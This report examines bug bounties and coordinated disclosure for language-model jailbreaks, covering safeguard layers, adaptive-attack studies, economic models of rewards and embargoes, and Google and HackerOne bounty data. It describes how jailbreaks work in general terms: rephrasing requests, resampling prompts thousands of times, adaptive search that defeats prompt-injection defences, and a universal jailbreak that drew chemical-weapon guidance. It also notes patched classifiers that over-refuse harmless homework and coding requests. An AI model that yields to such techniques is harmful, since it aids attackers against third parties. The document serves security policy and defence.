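# Bug bounties and disclosure rules for jailbreaks of language models

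## What jailbreaks, bug bounties and coordinated disclosure are

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to produce output that its safeguards are meant to block. Suppose a publisher runs a chatbot that must never reveal the ending of a detective novel. A reader finds that the bot names the murderer if the question is phrased as a homework exercise, and she reports this. The publisher trains a filter on her prompt and a few hundred paraphrases of it, and the prompt stops working. A week later, someone else gets the ending by asking for a theatre review. Pupils also complain that the bot now refuses to help with homework on any novel.

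A jailbreak matters much more when it produces help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon than when it reveals a harmless spoiler. To deal with jailbreaks, AI developers have borrowed two practices from software security. A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders for reports of flaws that meet stated conditions. Coordinated disclosure means reporting a flaw privately to those who can fix it, then publishing it at an agreed time. Both practices developed around errors in program code, and jailbreaks differ from those errors in ways that change what a reward can achieve.

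### What stands in an attacker's way

A developer's first defence is training the model to decline dangerous requests. Safety classifiers, which are separate AI systems, check requests or answers and block those they classify as harmful. The developer also monitors past traffic for patterns of misuse, closes the accounts of people who abuse the service, and may restrict who can get an account. No single layer is a perfect defence, but together they make misuse very difficult, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which the company published when it brought back a model it had taken offline after a jailbreak report and a US government order.

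People can therefore disagree about whether a given trick is a jailbreak. When an AI researcher published a way to get Claude Fable 5 to continue despite its refusals, Anthropic told SecurityWeek that this was not a jailbreak, because the classifiers run separately and the trick had not disabled them. Anthropic was judging its own product, but its point about how the layers work is fair.

Classifiers miss some harmful requests and block some harmless ones, which are called false positives. To miss fewer harmful requests, Anthropic sets its classifiers to block a band of requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. This increases false positives. Anthropic calls a technique a minor jailbreak if it only gets requests in this band past the classifiers. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one specific behaviour, while a universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests.

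Definitions of a "universal" jailbreak differ in how wide a range of requests it must work on. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a think-tank brief on US policy, applies the term to added text that draws out prohibited answers to many different requests, possibly in unrelated fields. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, a test of leading models by the non-profit FAR.AI, needed a measurable criterion and chose a success rate above 75% in at least one of five domains (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber). A technique that works on nearly every chemistry request and on nothing else is universal by that rule. The rules of a bounty that pays only for universal jailbreaks have to define the term in advance.

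The person who asked for a theatre review made an adaptive attack, one that its author designs or revises in response to a particular defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested such attacks on 12 published defences, most with reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers tuned general search methods against each defence and added a contest with more than 500 human participants. The success rate rose above 90% against most of the defences. Two defences that rearrange or mark the prompt had let through as little as 1% of a fixed list of known attacks, but let through more than 95% once the search adapted to them. These two guard against prompt injection, a related problem in which a third party plants instructions in material the model reads. The researchers deliberately gave their attackers ample computing power and did not try to measure how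 hard each defence was to break, so a defence could fail this test and still make attacks much harder.

The expense does differ between developers. In July 2026 Timm and colleagues combined publicly known techniques at random and put the cost of finding one universal jailbreak at about $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But they left out every method that adjusts itself to the target's replies, and by early August Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken*, could point to a universal jailbreak that had drawn cyberattack help from GPT-5.6 Sol. (Gleave runs FAR.AI and worked on the leaderboard as well.)

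New jailbreaks will probably keep coming. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government testing body, found that every system it tested could be bypassed in some way, according to UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025). Anthropic suspects that no provider can currently make a model perfectly resistant. According to CNAS's brief, this is because a model learns the line between allowed and refused requests from examples, and no set of examples defines that line for every request. Defenders can still make temporary progress. In January 2026 Anthropic reported a set of defences that had held off universal jailbreaks through 1,700 hours of testing. In April AISI found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours.

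### How software security arrived at the embargo

The debate over whether to publish security weaknesses is older than computers. Nineteenth-century locksmiths argued about whether to keep the defects of locks within the trade. Computing gained an institution for handling such weaknesses in November 1988, after a self-spreading program known as the Morris worm, when the US defence research agency DARPA directed the creation of the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) in Pittsburgh. Vulnerabilities are flaws that let an attacker do what a system should not allow. CERT/CC takes in reports of them, brings the affected companies together and publishes advisories.

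Companies often like a policy of secrecy, but its weakness is rediscovery, when someone else independently finds the same flaw. The Software Engineering Institute's *CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) warns that whatever one person can find, another can find too, and that not all of them will report it. The opposite policy is full disclosure, in which the finder publishes everything at once, typically with less than a day's notice to the company or none. Its defenders argue that customers can't demand a repair for a flaw they have never heard of, so the company has little reason to hurry, and that criminals may already know about the flaw. Opponents answer that most users can do nothing until a repair exists, and that publication gives a working method to attackers who would never have found it themselves.

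The compromise relies on an embargo, a limited period in which those who know of the flaw keep it from the public to allow time for a fix. The finder tells the company and proposes a date. According to CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?*, if the company does not answer or will not agree to a date, the finder may publish anyway when the period ends. The company therefore cannot keep the flaw secret just by refusing to cooperate. Google made fixed deadlines common practice, usually 90 or 120 days, or 7 if attackers are already using the flaw. People used to call this "responsible disclosure", but CERT/CC prefers "coordinated" because "responsible" draws attention to who is behaving well rather than to the flaw.

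In the Software Engineering Institute's guide, a case moves through discovery, reporting, checking and ranking, repair, public notice, and deployment, when the people who run the software install the repair. A coordinator such as CERT/CC is most useful when several companies share the flaw, the finder is inexperienced, or the parties disagree. The guide calls disclosure a "wicked problem" because some answers are better than others in a given setting, but none is the right one.

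In 2009 three well-known researchers launched a campaign for payment called "No More Free Bugs", arguing that companies were profiting from work they did not pay for. *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure programme effectiveness* (Walshe and Simpson, 2022) describes how organisations increasingly use bug bounty programmes and vulnerability disclosure programmes to draw on outside researchers. A vulnerability disclosure programme is an official channel for reporting flaws, with or without payment.

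A finder's experience of such a programme depends largely on two legal instruments, non-disclosure agreements and safe harbours. A non-disclosure agreement, or NDA, is a contract that forbids a participant to reveal findings. Unlike an embargo, which ends on a set date, an NDA may never expire, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that the NDAs in AI bounties cover even jailbreaks that the developer has already fixed. A safe harbour is a promise not to punish or sue researchers who test in good faith within stated rules. Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, want AI developers to make that promise because terms of service often prohibit reverse engineering or automated data collection, and a broad reading of those terms would cover ordinary safety research. Jailbreak testers need this protection even more, because they have to send the requests that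 the developer's monitoring is meant to catch, and the developer cannot easily tell that they are acting in good faith.

British officials were among those who hoped the software model would work for AI. In September 2025 the National Cyber Security Centre and AISI welcomed the first bounties for getting past AI safeguards, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. They added that a programme does not automatically make a model safer and that sorting the reports could be expensive. They left basic questions open, including what incentives to offer, how to judge severity, and what to do about attacks that work on several companies' models.

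### How a jailbreak differs from a software bug

Many software flaws produce the same failure every time someone triggers them. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt may fail nine times and work on the tenth. If each try succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. A technique that works once in a thousand tries therefore has about a 63% chance of working at least once in a thousand. *Defense Against the Dark Prompts* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers repeatedly resubmitted prompts with trivial changes. With 10,000 samples, their success rate reached 89% on GPT-4o and 78% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both models date from 2024, so the figures don't describe current models, but the arithmetic still applies. It also shows why monitoring matters, since thousands of failed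 attempts from one account are easy to notice.

Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) argue in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* that a report must meet some statistical threshold before it counts as a flaw, because a machine-learning model has no distinct exploited and unexploited states. Longpre and Appel accordingly recommend that reports state how often the bad output appears. For a bounty, someone has to decide how many successes in how many tries earn a payment.

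The patch, meaning any change made to stop a reported jailbreak, is statistical too. A programmer can often fix ordinary software by correcting the faulty lines, but a model has no such lines. Cattell and colleagues list retraining the model, changing its architecture or redefining its purpose as the possible remedies. A developer can also leave the model alone and retrain a classifier, as Anthropic did for the jailbreak reported in Fable 5. Anthropic says that the new classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases but flags more harmless requests in routine coding and debugging. The 99% figure does not measure how well the classifier blocks a reworked version of the technique, which is what an attacker would try next. Timm and colleagues assumed that providers had patched well-known prompts word for word, so they built their test set by writing new prompts that used the same mechanisms.

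People disagree about how much a patch can cover, and a good part of the case for bounties depends on the answer. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report Google's position that disclosure programmes are the wrong tool for jailbreaks because fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. They reply that some methods let a defender block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. If so, one paid report can prevent many attacks, but if Google is right, it may lead only to a patch that blocks one prompt and annoys some users.

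The repair is easier in one respect. Most people reach these models through the developer's own servers, so a new classifier protects them all at once, without customers having to install an update. If a model can be downloaded, existing copies stay as they are. Cattell and colleagues point out a drawback of fixes made on the developer's servers, which is that outsiders cannot see which version they are using and cannot reproduce the problem after the fix. A finder who wants to show that the flaw was real therefore needs to keep good records.

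A single technique may also work on several developers' models. A faulty software component can similarly affect many products, but one can at least list the products that include it. With language models, the same weakness can recur in systems that share no code, and Longpre and Appel observe that researchers who do report often tell only one developer. If the embargo ends once that developer has a patch, publication may still endanger users of other models.

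The harm a jailbreak can do also depends on what the model can do and on what attackers could do without it. Even if the bot in the opening example had no working safeguards, nobody would be harmed. Anthropic illustrates this in the examples for Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), its draft severity scale, with Log4Shell, a software vulnerability that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell at that time would have been serious, assuming no other tool could find it. A jailbreak that produces the same finding today adds nothing, because every scanner already detects it. So a fair price for a jailbreak can fall while the technique stays the same, and rise again when the developer puts a more capable model behind the same safeguards.

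### What a finder can do

Someone who has a working jailbreak can report it, publish it, sell it or keep it. Reporting may bring money or credit if there is a channel for it and the finder accepts its terms. Publishing brings attention and puts pressure on the developer, but it also lets anyone who reads the post use the jailbreak before it is patched. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite Anthropic's own warning that without legitimate, well-paid channels, a malicious researcher may turn to the black market. According to the Software Engineering Institute's guide, a busy person can reasonably do nothing about a flaw in someone else's product, though criminals who want to go on using a jailbreak also keep quiet about it. These choices can overlap, since a jailbreak reported under an embargo is later published and one reported under an NDA may stay secret.

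Several kinds of evidence bear on how rewards and rules affect which of these options people choose. Economists have built formal models of the finder's choice. Years of data from ordinary software bounties show how researchers respond to money, and prize contests and developers' own bounties give some idea of how many jailbreaks a given sum brings in. Experiments in which one side patches and the other attacks again test how useful a report is once it arrives. The developers' written terms, the jailbreak reports of 2026 and the first trials of shared channels help indicate what happens to the finder and to the other companies affected. Most of this evidence concerns people who reported or published. Someone who sells a jailbreak, or keeps it for private use, seldom leaves a public record, so the effect of a bounty on those two choices must mostly be inferred.

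## Economic models of rewards, secrecy and disclosure

A bounty can affect whether someone looks for a jailbreak and what they do after finding one. The time needed for the search matters only to the first decision, because once someone has a working technique, that time is already spent whatever they do with it.

### The finder's choice

Suppose a researcher already has a jailbreak technique. Let *R* be the reward, *a* her estimate of the chance that the developer will accept her report and pay, and *P* the value to her of publishing, which may come from attention, a job offer or the satisfaction of forcing a fix. Her expected payment from reporting is *aR*. If the terms permanently forbid publication, she gives up *P* by reporting, so she prefers reporting to publishing only when *aR* is larger than *P*. Reporting must also be worth more to her than selling the technique or keeping it for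 herself.

Suppose, using illustrative numbers, that the reward *R* is $35,000 and the finder thinks her report has a 60% chance of acceptance. Reporting is then worth $21,000 to her, and she values publication at $8,000. A criminal offers her $60,000. She thinks there is a 50% chance he will pay, and she would give up $15,000 to avoid the legal danger and the guilt, so selling is worth $15,000 to her. She has no private use for the technique, so she reports it. But if she puts the chance of acceptance at 40%, reporting is worth only $14,000, and selling is slightly better. The developer can make reporting the better choice again by raising the reward above $37,500, or by keeping it at $35,000 and publishing criteria clear enough to raise her estimate above 43%.

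With a publication ban, the developer also has to offer more money to make reporting equally attractive. If the developer let her publish after an embargo, and the delay halved the value of publishing to her, reporting would be worth $25,000 to her instead of $21,000. To match that under a permanent ban, the developer would have to offer about $41,700. Some people do value being able to speak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe largely critical comments on the forum Hacker News about a bounty for biological jailbreaks of GPT-5.5, including one from a user who was interested in the work but thought an NDA "a lot to ask". Forum commenters are not a representative sample of capable testers, though.

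The criminal's offer is the least supported number in the example. Barton-Cooper and Gleave treat black-market sale as a risk, but the cases they cite involve use rather than sale. They point to reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram has been training its members in jailbreaking to troubleshoot weapons and plan attacks, and they say that Russian cybercriminals have already used jailbreaks. These cases are evidence of demand but not of a market with prices, and a group that trains its own members may have little need to buy jailbreaks.

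A bounty can be large enough to bring in a jailbreak that somebody found by accident, but too small to make a deliberate search worthwhile. If a search takes 150 hours and the finder values her time at $50 an hour, searching costs her $7,500. If one search in four succeeds and a success is worth $21,000 to her, the expected return is only $5,250, so she doesn't search. The reward would have to reach $50,000 for her to break even.

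*Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch* (Gersbach, Pitsuwan and Blieske, 2024) models a large group of people who each decide whether to search a system for flaws. Each person has a private cost of searching, which includes the time needed to study the system and build an attack environment, and the income lost from other programmes. The cost can be negative for someone who enjoys the work. The organisation announces a prize for each flaw and, if several people find the same one, picks the winner at random. A person searches if her expected winnings exceed her cost. Expected winnings fall as more people search, because the prize is more likely to go to someone else. The model therefore has a single cost threshold, and only people with costs below it search.

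Inviting more people to search for flaws has limited benefit. Gersbach and colleagues prove that the expected number of searchers levels off as the crowd grows without limit, provided that even the cheapest search costs something. In one of their examples, a flaw exists with probability one half, and each searcher would find it with probability one half if it exists. Finding it is worth 10 units to the organisation, the lowest search cost is 1 and the prize budget is 5. If the organisation offers its whole budget for that flaw, their formulas give an average of 0.93 searchers and a 37% chance that anybody finds the flaw if it exists. The organisation would do best with an average of 1.83 searchers, which would raise that chance to 60%, but an ordinary prize within its budget can't attract that many.

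Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang built a model in which researchers compete to find flaws with attackers as well as with one another. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (2026) restates the model. Only the first valid report of a flaw earns the bounty, and a researcher's chance of being first to a severe flaw depends on her effort relative to that of her rivals, including attackers. Gal-Or and colleagues prove that a company earns more by running a programme with well-chosen positive bounties than by having no programme.

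The model does not settle whether a bounty makes attackers try less hard. In one version, a hacker's best level of effort depends on what rivals do, and in the other it doesn't. The model also assumes that once an attacker exploits a flaw, the company identifies and patches it. This assumption fits break-ins that leave damage behind better than it fits jailbreaks, because a developer may never notice someone who quietly gets forbidden answers out of a chatbot. The attacker's lead then lasts much longer than in the model.

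### When to publish

A company does not bear all the harm that a flaw in its product causes, so it has less reason to fix the flaw quickly than the public would like. Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, study the protected period, the time a company gets to release a patch before a body such as CERT/CC publishes the flaw. In their model, the company typically patches later than would be best for society, and a coordinator acting in the public interest shortens the period to speed up the patch. They also find that a longer period does not always produce a better patch.

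An example with illustrative numbers shows how a deadline can help or backfire. If a flaw does one unit of harm each day while it is secret, and finishing a patch in *t* days costs the company 900/*t* units, the total cost to society is 900/*t* + *t*, which is lowest at 30 days. A company that bears only a quarter of the harm minimises 900/*t* + *t*/4 instead, and takes 60 days.

Now suppose a coordinator publishes on day 30, whether or not a patch is ready, and publication doubles the daily harm. The company finishes on about day 42, 18 days sooner than without a deadline, but its users spend 12 days exposed to everyone who read the announcement. The total cost is 76 units, against 75 with no deadline. A 42-day deadline would have produced the patch on the same day with no public exposure, at a cost of 64. If publication quadrupled the daily harm, the company would meet the 30-day deadline,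 and the coordinator would not have to publish before a patch was ready.

*Network Security* (Choi, Fershtman and Gandal, 2010) examines a company's choice between announcing a vulnerability and keeping quiet. Announcing it with an update protects only the customers who install the update, and helps attackers find the vulnerability on everyone else's machines. A company can therefore have a good reason to keep quiet, and forcing it to disclose may not help its customers. This reason mostly doesn't apply to a language model on the developer's own servers, where customers have nothing to install, but it does apply when several developers share a weakness.

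The risk of hostile rediscovery also grows as an embargo goes on. If such rediscoveries arrive at a constant average rate of λ a day, the chance of at least one during an embargo of *T* days is 1 − exp(−λ*T*). With one every 200 days on average (again illustrative), the chance is 14% after 30 days and 36% after 90. With one every 50 days, the chances are 45% and 83%. For ordinary software, researchers can estimate λ from how often separate people report the same flaw.

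Suppose the embargo ends when the patch arrives or after *T* days, whichever comes first, and the patch is equally likely to arrive on any day. Let *r* be the harm from publishing an unpatched flaw, divided by the harm that one hostile finder would do by using it in secret until the patch. It is best to publish when the chance of hostile rediscovery reaches *r*, which gives *T* = −ln(1 − *r*)/λ. If *r* is 0.3, the best embargo is 71 days at the slower rate and 18 days at the faster one. If *r* is 1 or more, it is best to wait for the patch however long it takes.

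According to *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, disclosure can be the best policy only when searching for an unknown flaw costs the attacker little. When search is cheap, attackers rediscover flaws quickly. FAR.AI's estimate of $58 for a universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5 suggests that search is very cheap for some language models, so embargoes on such jailbreaks should perhaps be short.

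But *r* is probably much higher for jailbreaks than for software vulnerabilities. A customer who hears of a flaw in a mail server can switch the server off. The victims of a cyberattack planned with a jailbroken chatbot are often not its customers, and they can do little with a warning about someone else's chatbot. If warnings avert so little harm, *r* is near or above 1, and a fixed deadline can be justified only by the pressure it puts on the developer. This conclusion is inferred from who the victims are and is not a result from the economics papers.

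If a patch stops only half the variants, waiting for it averts only half the harm of publication. In the formula, *r* becomes *r*/2, and the 71 days shrink to 33. This assumes that the developer patches once and researchers then publish everything. If the developer keeps patching and each round stops half of the remaining variants, three rounds leave one in eight, which may justify a longer embargo. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose terms that suit partial patches fairly well, under which researchers would keep full prompts and harmful outputs confidential but could describe the work at a high level after a fix or a reasonable delay.

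### Ways of paying

The usual software bounty pays only the first person to report a flaw. Suppose ten people search for the same jailbreak and each has a one-in-four chance of finding it. On average 2.5 of them find it, but at most one is paid. Each searcher therefore has about a 9% chance of payment, compared with 25% if she searched alone. The developer pays nothing for duplicates and hears about the flaw early, since a finder who delays may lose the prize. But some capable people stay away, and others send half-finished reports to be first.

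Under this rule, the developer must decide when two reports describe the same flaw. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025), which found that Google received more high-value bugs after raising its rewards, reports that Google counts bugs as duplicates when they come from the same underlying problem. Almost any two jailbreaks share an underlying problem, which is that the model or classifier has learned an imperfect boundary between what to allow and what to block. A developer who applied Google's definition strictly could therefore reject nearly every jailbreak report as a duplicate.

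Paying for every valid finding, including repeats, encourages effort because researchers need not fear that someone else will report first. But the developer then pays for the same information several times, and friends can share one technique and each collect on it. If minor and severe flaws earn similar rewards, people will look for the minor ones. Gal-Or and colleagues assume that non-expert researchers search only for non-severe flaws, because severe ones would take them too much effort. On that assumption, generous payment for minor flaws attracts people who would never find a severe one. A developer can limit this by paying much more for severe flaws, but then has to grade every report.

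Low-quality reports are a problem under either rule because they take little effort to send. A report with a 1% chance of earning $35,000 is worth $350 on average to its author, who may need only ten minutes to write it. Gersbach and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Zhao, Laszka and Grossklags in which fewer than 25% of submissions across the major bounty platforms were valid. If checking each report costs a developer, say, $200, and one in four is valid, the developer spends $800 on checking for every valid report. Raising the reward increases the number of both serious searches and long-shot reports.

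A developer that doesn't know what a jailbreak costs to find could start with a low reward and raise it until somebody claims it. The claimed amount would then give some indication of how hard the model is to break. However, a finder who already has a jailbreak gains by waiting. If, for illustration, the reward rises by $500 a day and there is a 2% chance each day that a rival claims it, she does best to wait until it reaches $25,000, the daily rise divided by the daily risk. If the risk is 1%, she waits for $50,000. The delay is therefore longest for the techniques that the fewest other people can find. A low starting reward does discourage junk submissions at the beginning, and if only the first claim counts, duplicates take time to check but don't add to the payout. Gersbach and colleagues fix all prizes before the search begins, so their results don't cover this scheme.

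An auction would let bidders set the price. But a buyer can't judge a jailbreak without seeing it work, and after a demonstration a developer may no longer need to buy it, because the demonstration runs on the developer's own servers, which can log the prompt. Opening the auction to outsiders would protect the seller and raise the price, which would encourage people to search harder for jailbreaks, but it would also attract bids from the people the safeguards are meant to stop. An auction also wouldn't prevent two finders from selling the same technique, or one finder from selling it twice. Requiring sellers to pay a deposit, which they forfeit if the technique fails, would keep out most worthless submissions.

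Of these schemes, planting a flaw has the most developed theory. Gersbach and colleagues suggest that an organisation plant a flaw in its own system and offer a prize for finding it. The chance of winning attracts searchers, who may find real flaws as well. One planted flaw is enough, and it should be easy to find, since the aim is to reward people for searching. In their example with the budget of 5, adding a planted flaw lets the organisation attract the 1.83 searchers it wants and raises the chance of finding the real flaw from 37% to 60%. Expected prize payments roughly double, because without the planted flaw the organisation seldom paid out its full budget. With a budget above about 6.1, an ordinary prize could attract enough searchers and the organisation would not need a planted flaw.

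A planted flaw attracts many duplicate reports, but the organisation can check them quickly because it already knows the flaw. Gersbach and colleagues also suggest that the organisation can first read submissions from people who found the planted flaw, since they have presumably done some work. From the number of such people, it can roughly estimate how many are searching and how far they have got.

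Participants need some assurance that the planted flaw exists. The organisation can publish a cryptographic commitment, which is a sealed record that it cannot later alter, and open it when the search ends. A zero-knowledge proof would let participants verify from the start that the flaw exists without learning where it is, though such proofs are hard to produce for practical software.

Deliberately planting a flaw in the safeguards of a live language model would also help attackers. A developer could avoid this by hiding a harmless secret, such as the ending of a detective novel, behind a weak guard, but the theory would then fit less well. In the theory, one fixed cost covers a search for all flaws, both planted and real, whereas someone looking for the novel's ending could collect the reward without testing the safeguards on biology.

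### Techniques that keep changing

Gersbach and colleagues assume that flaws exist independently of one another and that people find them independently. This assumption is reasonable for unrelated coding errors but describes jailbreaks poorly, because someone who finds a jailbreak may have a dozen variants that all work for the same reason. The claims about variants below are therefore inferences.

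In an illustrative case, a finder has three variants of one technique, the developer pays $35,000 for each report it accepts as new, and any variant she holds back has an even chance of surviving each patch. If she reports all three at once, the developer treats them as one finding and pays once. If she instead reports one at a time, waiting for each patch and then reporting another variant if one still works, she collects 1.875 rewards on average, or about $65,600. Meanwhile, anyone else who finds a withheld variant can use it while it still works.

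The gain from hoarding variants depends heavily on how broad each patch is. If each patch leaves a held-back variant only a one-in-ten chance of surviving, the researcher collects 1.19 rewards on average, and her gain over reporting everything at once falls from about $30,600 to about $6,700. A developer that patches broadly can therefore pay less for a complete report. Competition also reduces the gain from hoarding, since a rival may report one of her variants while she waits.

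The payment schemes create different incentives for a researcher who has found several variants of one jailbreak technique. Payment for every finding rewards her for splitting one technique into three reports. Rising rewards make waiting even more attractive, because the price of the second variant goes up while the developer patches the first. A first-finder rule discourages hoarding if the developer rejects later variants as duplicates, but then nobody has a reason to report a variant that survived the patch, which is the report the developer most needs. In an auction, the buyer has to guess how many variants the seller has kept. Planting a flaw doesn't change what she does with her unreported variants.

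The developer could instead pay for the whole family, with one larger reward for the mechanism and every variant the finder knows. In the first example it would have to offer about $65,600, or somewhat less if she dislikes waiting or fears a rival. It can't verify that she has handed over everything. It could withhold part of the money for a few months and pay it only if no close variant turns up, but she would then bear the risk that a stranger will discover one. Someone also has to decide which techniques belong to a family, and a developer that decides alone saves money by defining families broadly. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want finders to be able to appeal to an independent expert about severity, and the same expert could settle what counts as a new technique.

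### What a report costs the developer

The analysis so far has assumed that the developer wants to know about jailbreaks and hesitates only over the price. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who write from the finder's side, give reasons to doubt this. Developers like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing, and admitting that someone found a universal jailbreak damages that claim. Since developers also grade the reports themselves, they have a motive to understate severity, which lowers *a* in the finder's choice. If a developer does this often, its $35,000 reward will eventually attract about as much effort as a $20,000 reward from a developer that grades honestly.

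Legal liability may give developers a reason to avoid hearing about jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that this is partly why some people who report jailbreaks get no response. They cite a 2024 warning by legal scholars that a developer may create evidence for later negligence suits by documenting its model's dangers. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent xAI a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply, though understaffing could also explain this.

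Barton-Cooper and Gleave also point out that in April 2026 OpenAI testified in favour of SB 3444, a bill to limit liability for mass harm traceable to frontier AI, and retreated after a public backlash. This is good evidence that liability worries the company, but weak evidence that any developer ignores reports because of it. An unanswered email is still a record, and a court might think worse of a developer that ignored a warning than of one that fixed the problem. Fear of liability better explains why a developer would offer no reporting channel, or accept reports only from people who have signed an NDA.

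False positives are a more ordinary cost, and possibly a larger one. To use illustrative figures again, suppose a service handles 10 million requests a day, a patched classifier blocks an extra 0.1% of them by mistake, and each mistake costs the developer 50 cents in lost business. The patch then costs $5,000 a day. After a week, the losses equal a one-time reward of $35,000, and they continue until someone improves the classifier. Anthropic's repair to Fable 5 had a cost of this kind.

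Gersbach and colleagues assign a value to finding a flaw and leave the repair out of their model. If a patch stops only half the variants, or if false positives cancel half its benefit, finding the flaw in their example is worth 5 units instead of 10. The best number of searchers drops from 1.83 to 0.45, and the organisation does best with a 20% chance of finding the flaw. It has no reason to plant a decoy, because its budget can already attract more searchers than it wants. The public may well want more searching, since much of the harm from a missed jailbreak falls on people who have no dealings with the developer.

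## Field data from bug bounties for ordinary software

Theory predicts that a higher reward will attract more searchers, but not how many more flaws they will find. Netscape began paying outsiders for flaws in 1995 and many companies have followed, so researchers have plenty of records to study. Most of these records are hard to interpret because companies choose their own rewards. A company that pays well may also be more famous or have more code to search, and either could explain why it gets more reports. The best evidence comes from Google, which suddenly raised its rewards after leaving them almost unchanged for a decade.

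### Google's reward increase

In July 2024 Google changed the rewards in its Google and Alphabet programme, one of several bounties it runs. The programme sorts targets into tiers by how much damage a flaw there could do. For Tier 0, where a flaw could have global impact, the maximum reward rose from $31,337 to $101,010. Rewards for low-priority targets stayed much the same.

Wang and colleagues, all affiliated with Google, compared bugs reported between January 2023 and the change with those reported in the following six months. They counted only vulnerabilities that Google's reviewers had confirmed and excluded duplicates and reports from grants or special events, which left 957 bugs from 487 researchers. For comparison, they used two other Google programmes whose posted rewards did not change, one for abuse of its services and one for open-source software.

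Google's monthly average rose from 35.4 bugs to 48.3, an increase of 37%. The average in the comparison programmes rose by 11%, which could easily be chance. Google's average payment per bug rose by 177%, from $1,507 to $4,175. The elasticity of supply, which is the percentage change in the number of bugs divided by the percentage change in the average payment, was therefore about 0.21. If the relationship held for smaller changes, doubling the payment would bring in about 20% more bugs.

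That is an expensive way to get more bugs. Multiplying the averages shows that Google's monthly spending on them went from about $53,000 to $202,000, or roughly $11,500 for each additional bug. Google was now paying more for bugs it would have received anyway. But the additional bugs were also better ones:

| Type of bug | Per month before | Per month after | Elasticity | 95% confidence interval |
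|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 35.4 | 48.3 | 0.21 | 0.09 to 0.45 |
| High or critical severity | 9.9 | 15.3 | 0.24 | 0.08 to 0.58 |
| High merit | 1.5 | 4.7 | 1.34 | 0.36 to 5.39 |
| Tier 0 | about 0.3 | about 3.3 | 7.24 | 2.20 to 32.44 |

Google's reviewers label reports of exceptional quality "high merit". The monthly Tier 0 figures are derived from the changes that Wang and colleagues report. They imply about 20 such bugs after the increase and only a handful before it. With so few, the elasticity of 7.24 is very uncertain, though even the bottom of its range is far above the figure for all bugs. Researchers seem to have moved to the targets that paid best, as the share of bugs in Tier 2, which covers ordinary Google applications, fell from about 29% to 14%.

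Wang and colleagues also tested whether the counts jumped in July 2024 by fitting one trend line to the months before the change and another to the months after. They estimated a jump of 10 a month for all bugs together, but the confidence interval ran from 8 fewer to 28 more. For Tier 0, they estimated a jump of 2.3 a month, which would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.028). The test is strict because it looks for an immediate jump, and a serious bug can take months to find.

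The extra reports may instead have come from publicity in October 2024, when Google gave its cloud products their own bounty programme. When Wang and colleagues removed cloud bugs, the overall count no longer rose, but Tier 0 and high-merit bugs still became more frequent. The evidence that the money brought in better bugs is therefore stronger than the evidence that it brought in more of them. The exact elasticities are less reliable, because the average payment depends partly on which bugs are reported, and it rose by 76% even in the comparison programmes.

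Both established researchers and newcomers contributed to the gain. People who had reported to Google before the change found more Tier 0 and high-merit bugs after it. The number of newcomers each month stayed about the same, but after the change a small group of them found far more in their first six months than earlier newcomers had. None of that group had come from Google's other programmes. Some may have come from other companies' bounties, in which case those companies lost some of the reports that Google gained.

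Wang and colleagues suggest that there are two kinds of researcher. Incidental researchers come across a bug while using a product, and need only enough money to make writing it up worthwhile. Professionals choose where to search, and a large reward can change their choice. This fits the theoretical distinction between paying someone to report a flaw and paying them to look for one. It also explains how a reward can triple without attracting more researchers.

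The effect of the increase may not last. Tier 0 and high-merit reports tapered off in late 2025, possibly because researchers had already found the easier bugs. By then other companies had also raised their rewards and bug hunters were using AI tools, so the causes are hard to separate.

### Price, age and competition on bounty platforms

Many companies run their bounties through a platform such as HackerOne, which recruits researchers and handles payments. In *Hacking for good*, Sridhar and Ng (2021) analysed more than 50,000 valid reports that HackerOne's clients received between 2014 and 2020. (Ng worked at HackerOne.) They estimated an elasticity between 0.1 and 0.2, close to Google's figure for all bugs. The median programme received four valid reports a month, and their estimates imply that doubling its bounty would bring in about half a report more a month. They think their elasticity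 estimate is probably too low because they had no measure of severity. Managers at HackerOne told them that the best hackers respond more to bounty size than beginners do, which is consistent with Google's data.

If money has such a small effect on the total, people must be reporting for other reasons too, such as reputation, practice or a wish to help. Fear of legal action can stop them. Sridhar and Ng cite a survey of 1,698 of HackerOne's top researchers in which nearly 25% had withheld a vulnerability because the company had no disclosure policy and they feared liability. A promise not to sue costs much less than tripling the rewards, and might bring in reports that a higher reward would not.

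Bug bounties may also compete with criminal buyers, though the evidence is weak. Financial companies received about 2.3 fewer valid reports a month than companies in most other industries. Sridhar and Ng point out that stolen bank accounts are easy to sell, so some hackers may prefer the black market. But banks may instead have better security and therefore fewer flaws to report, and the data can't distinguish these explanations.

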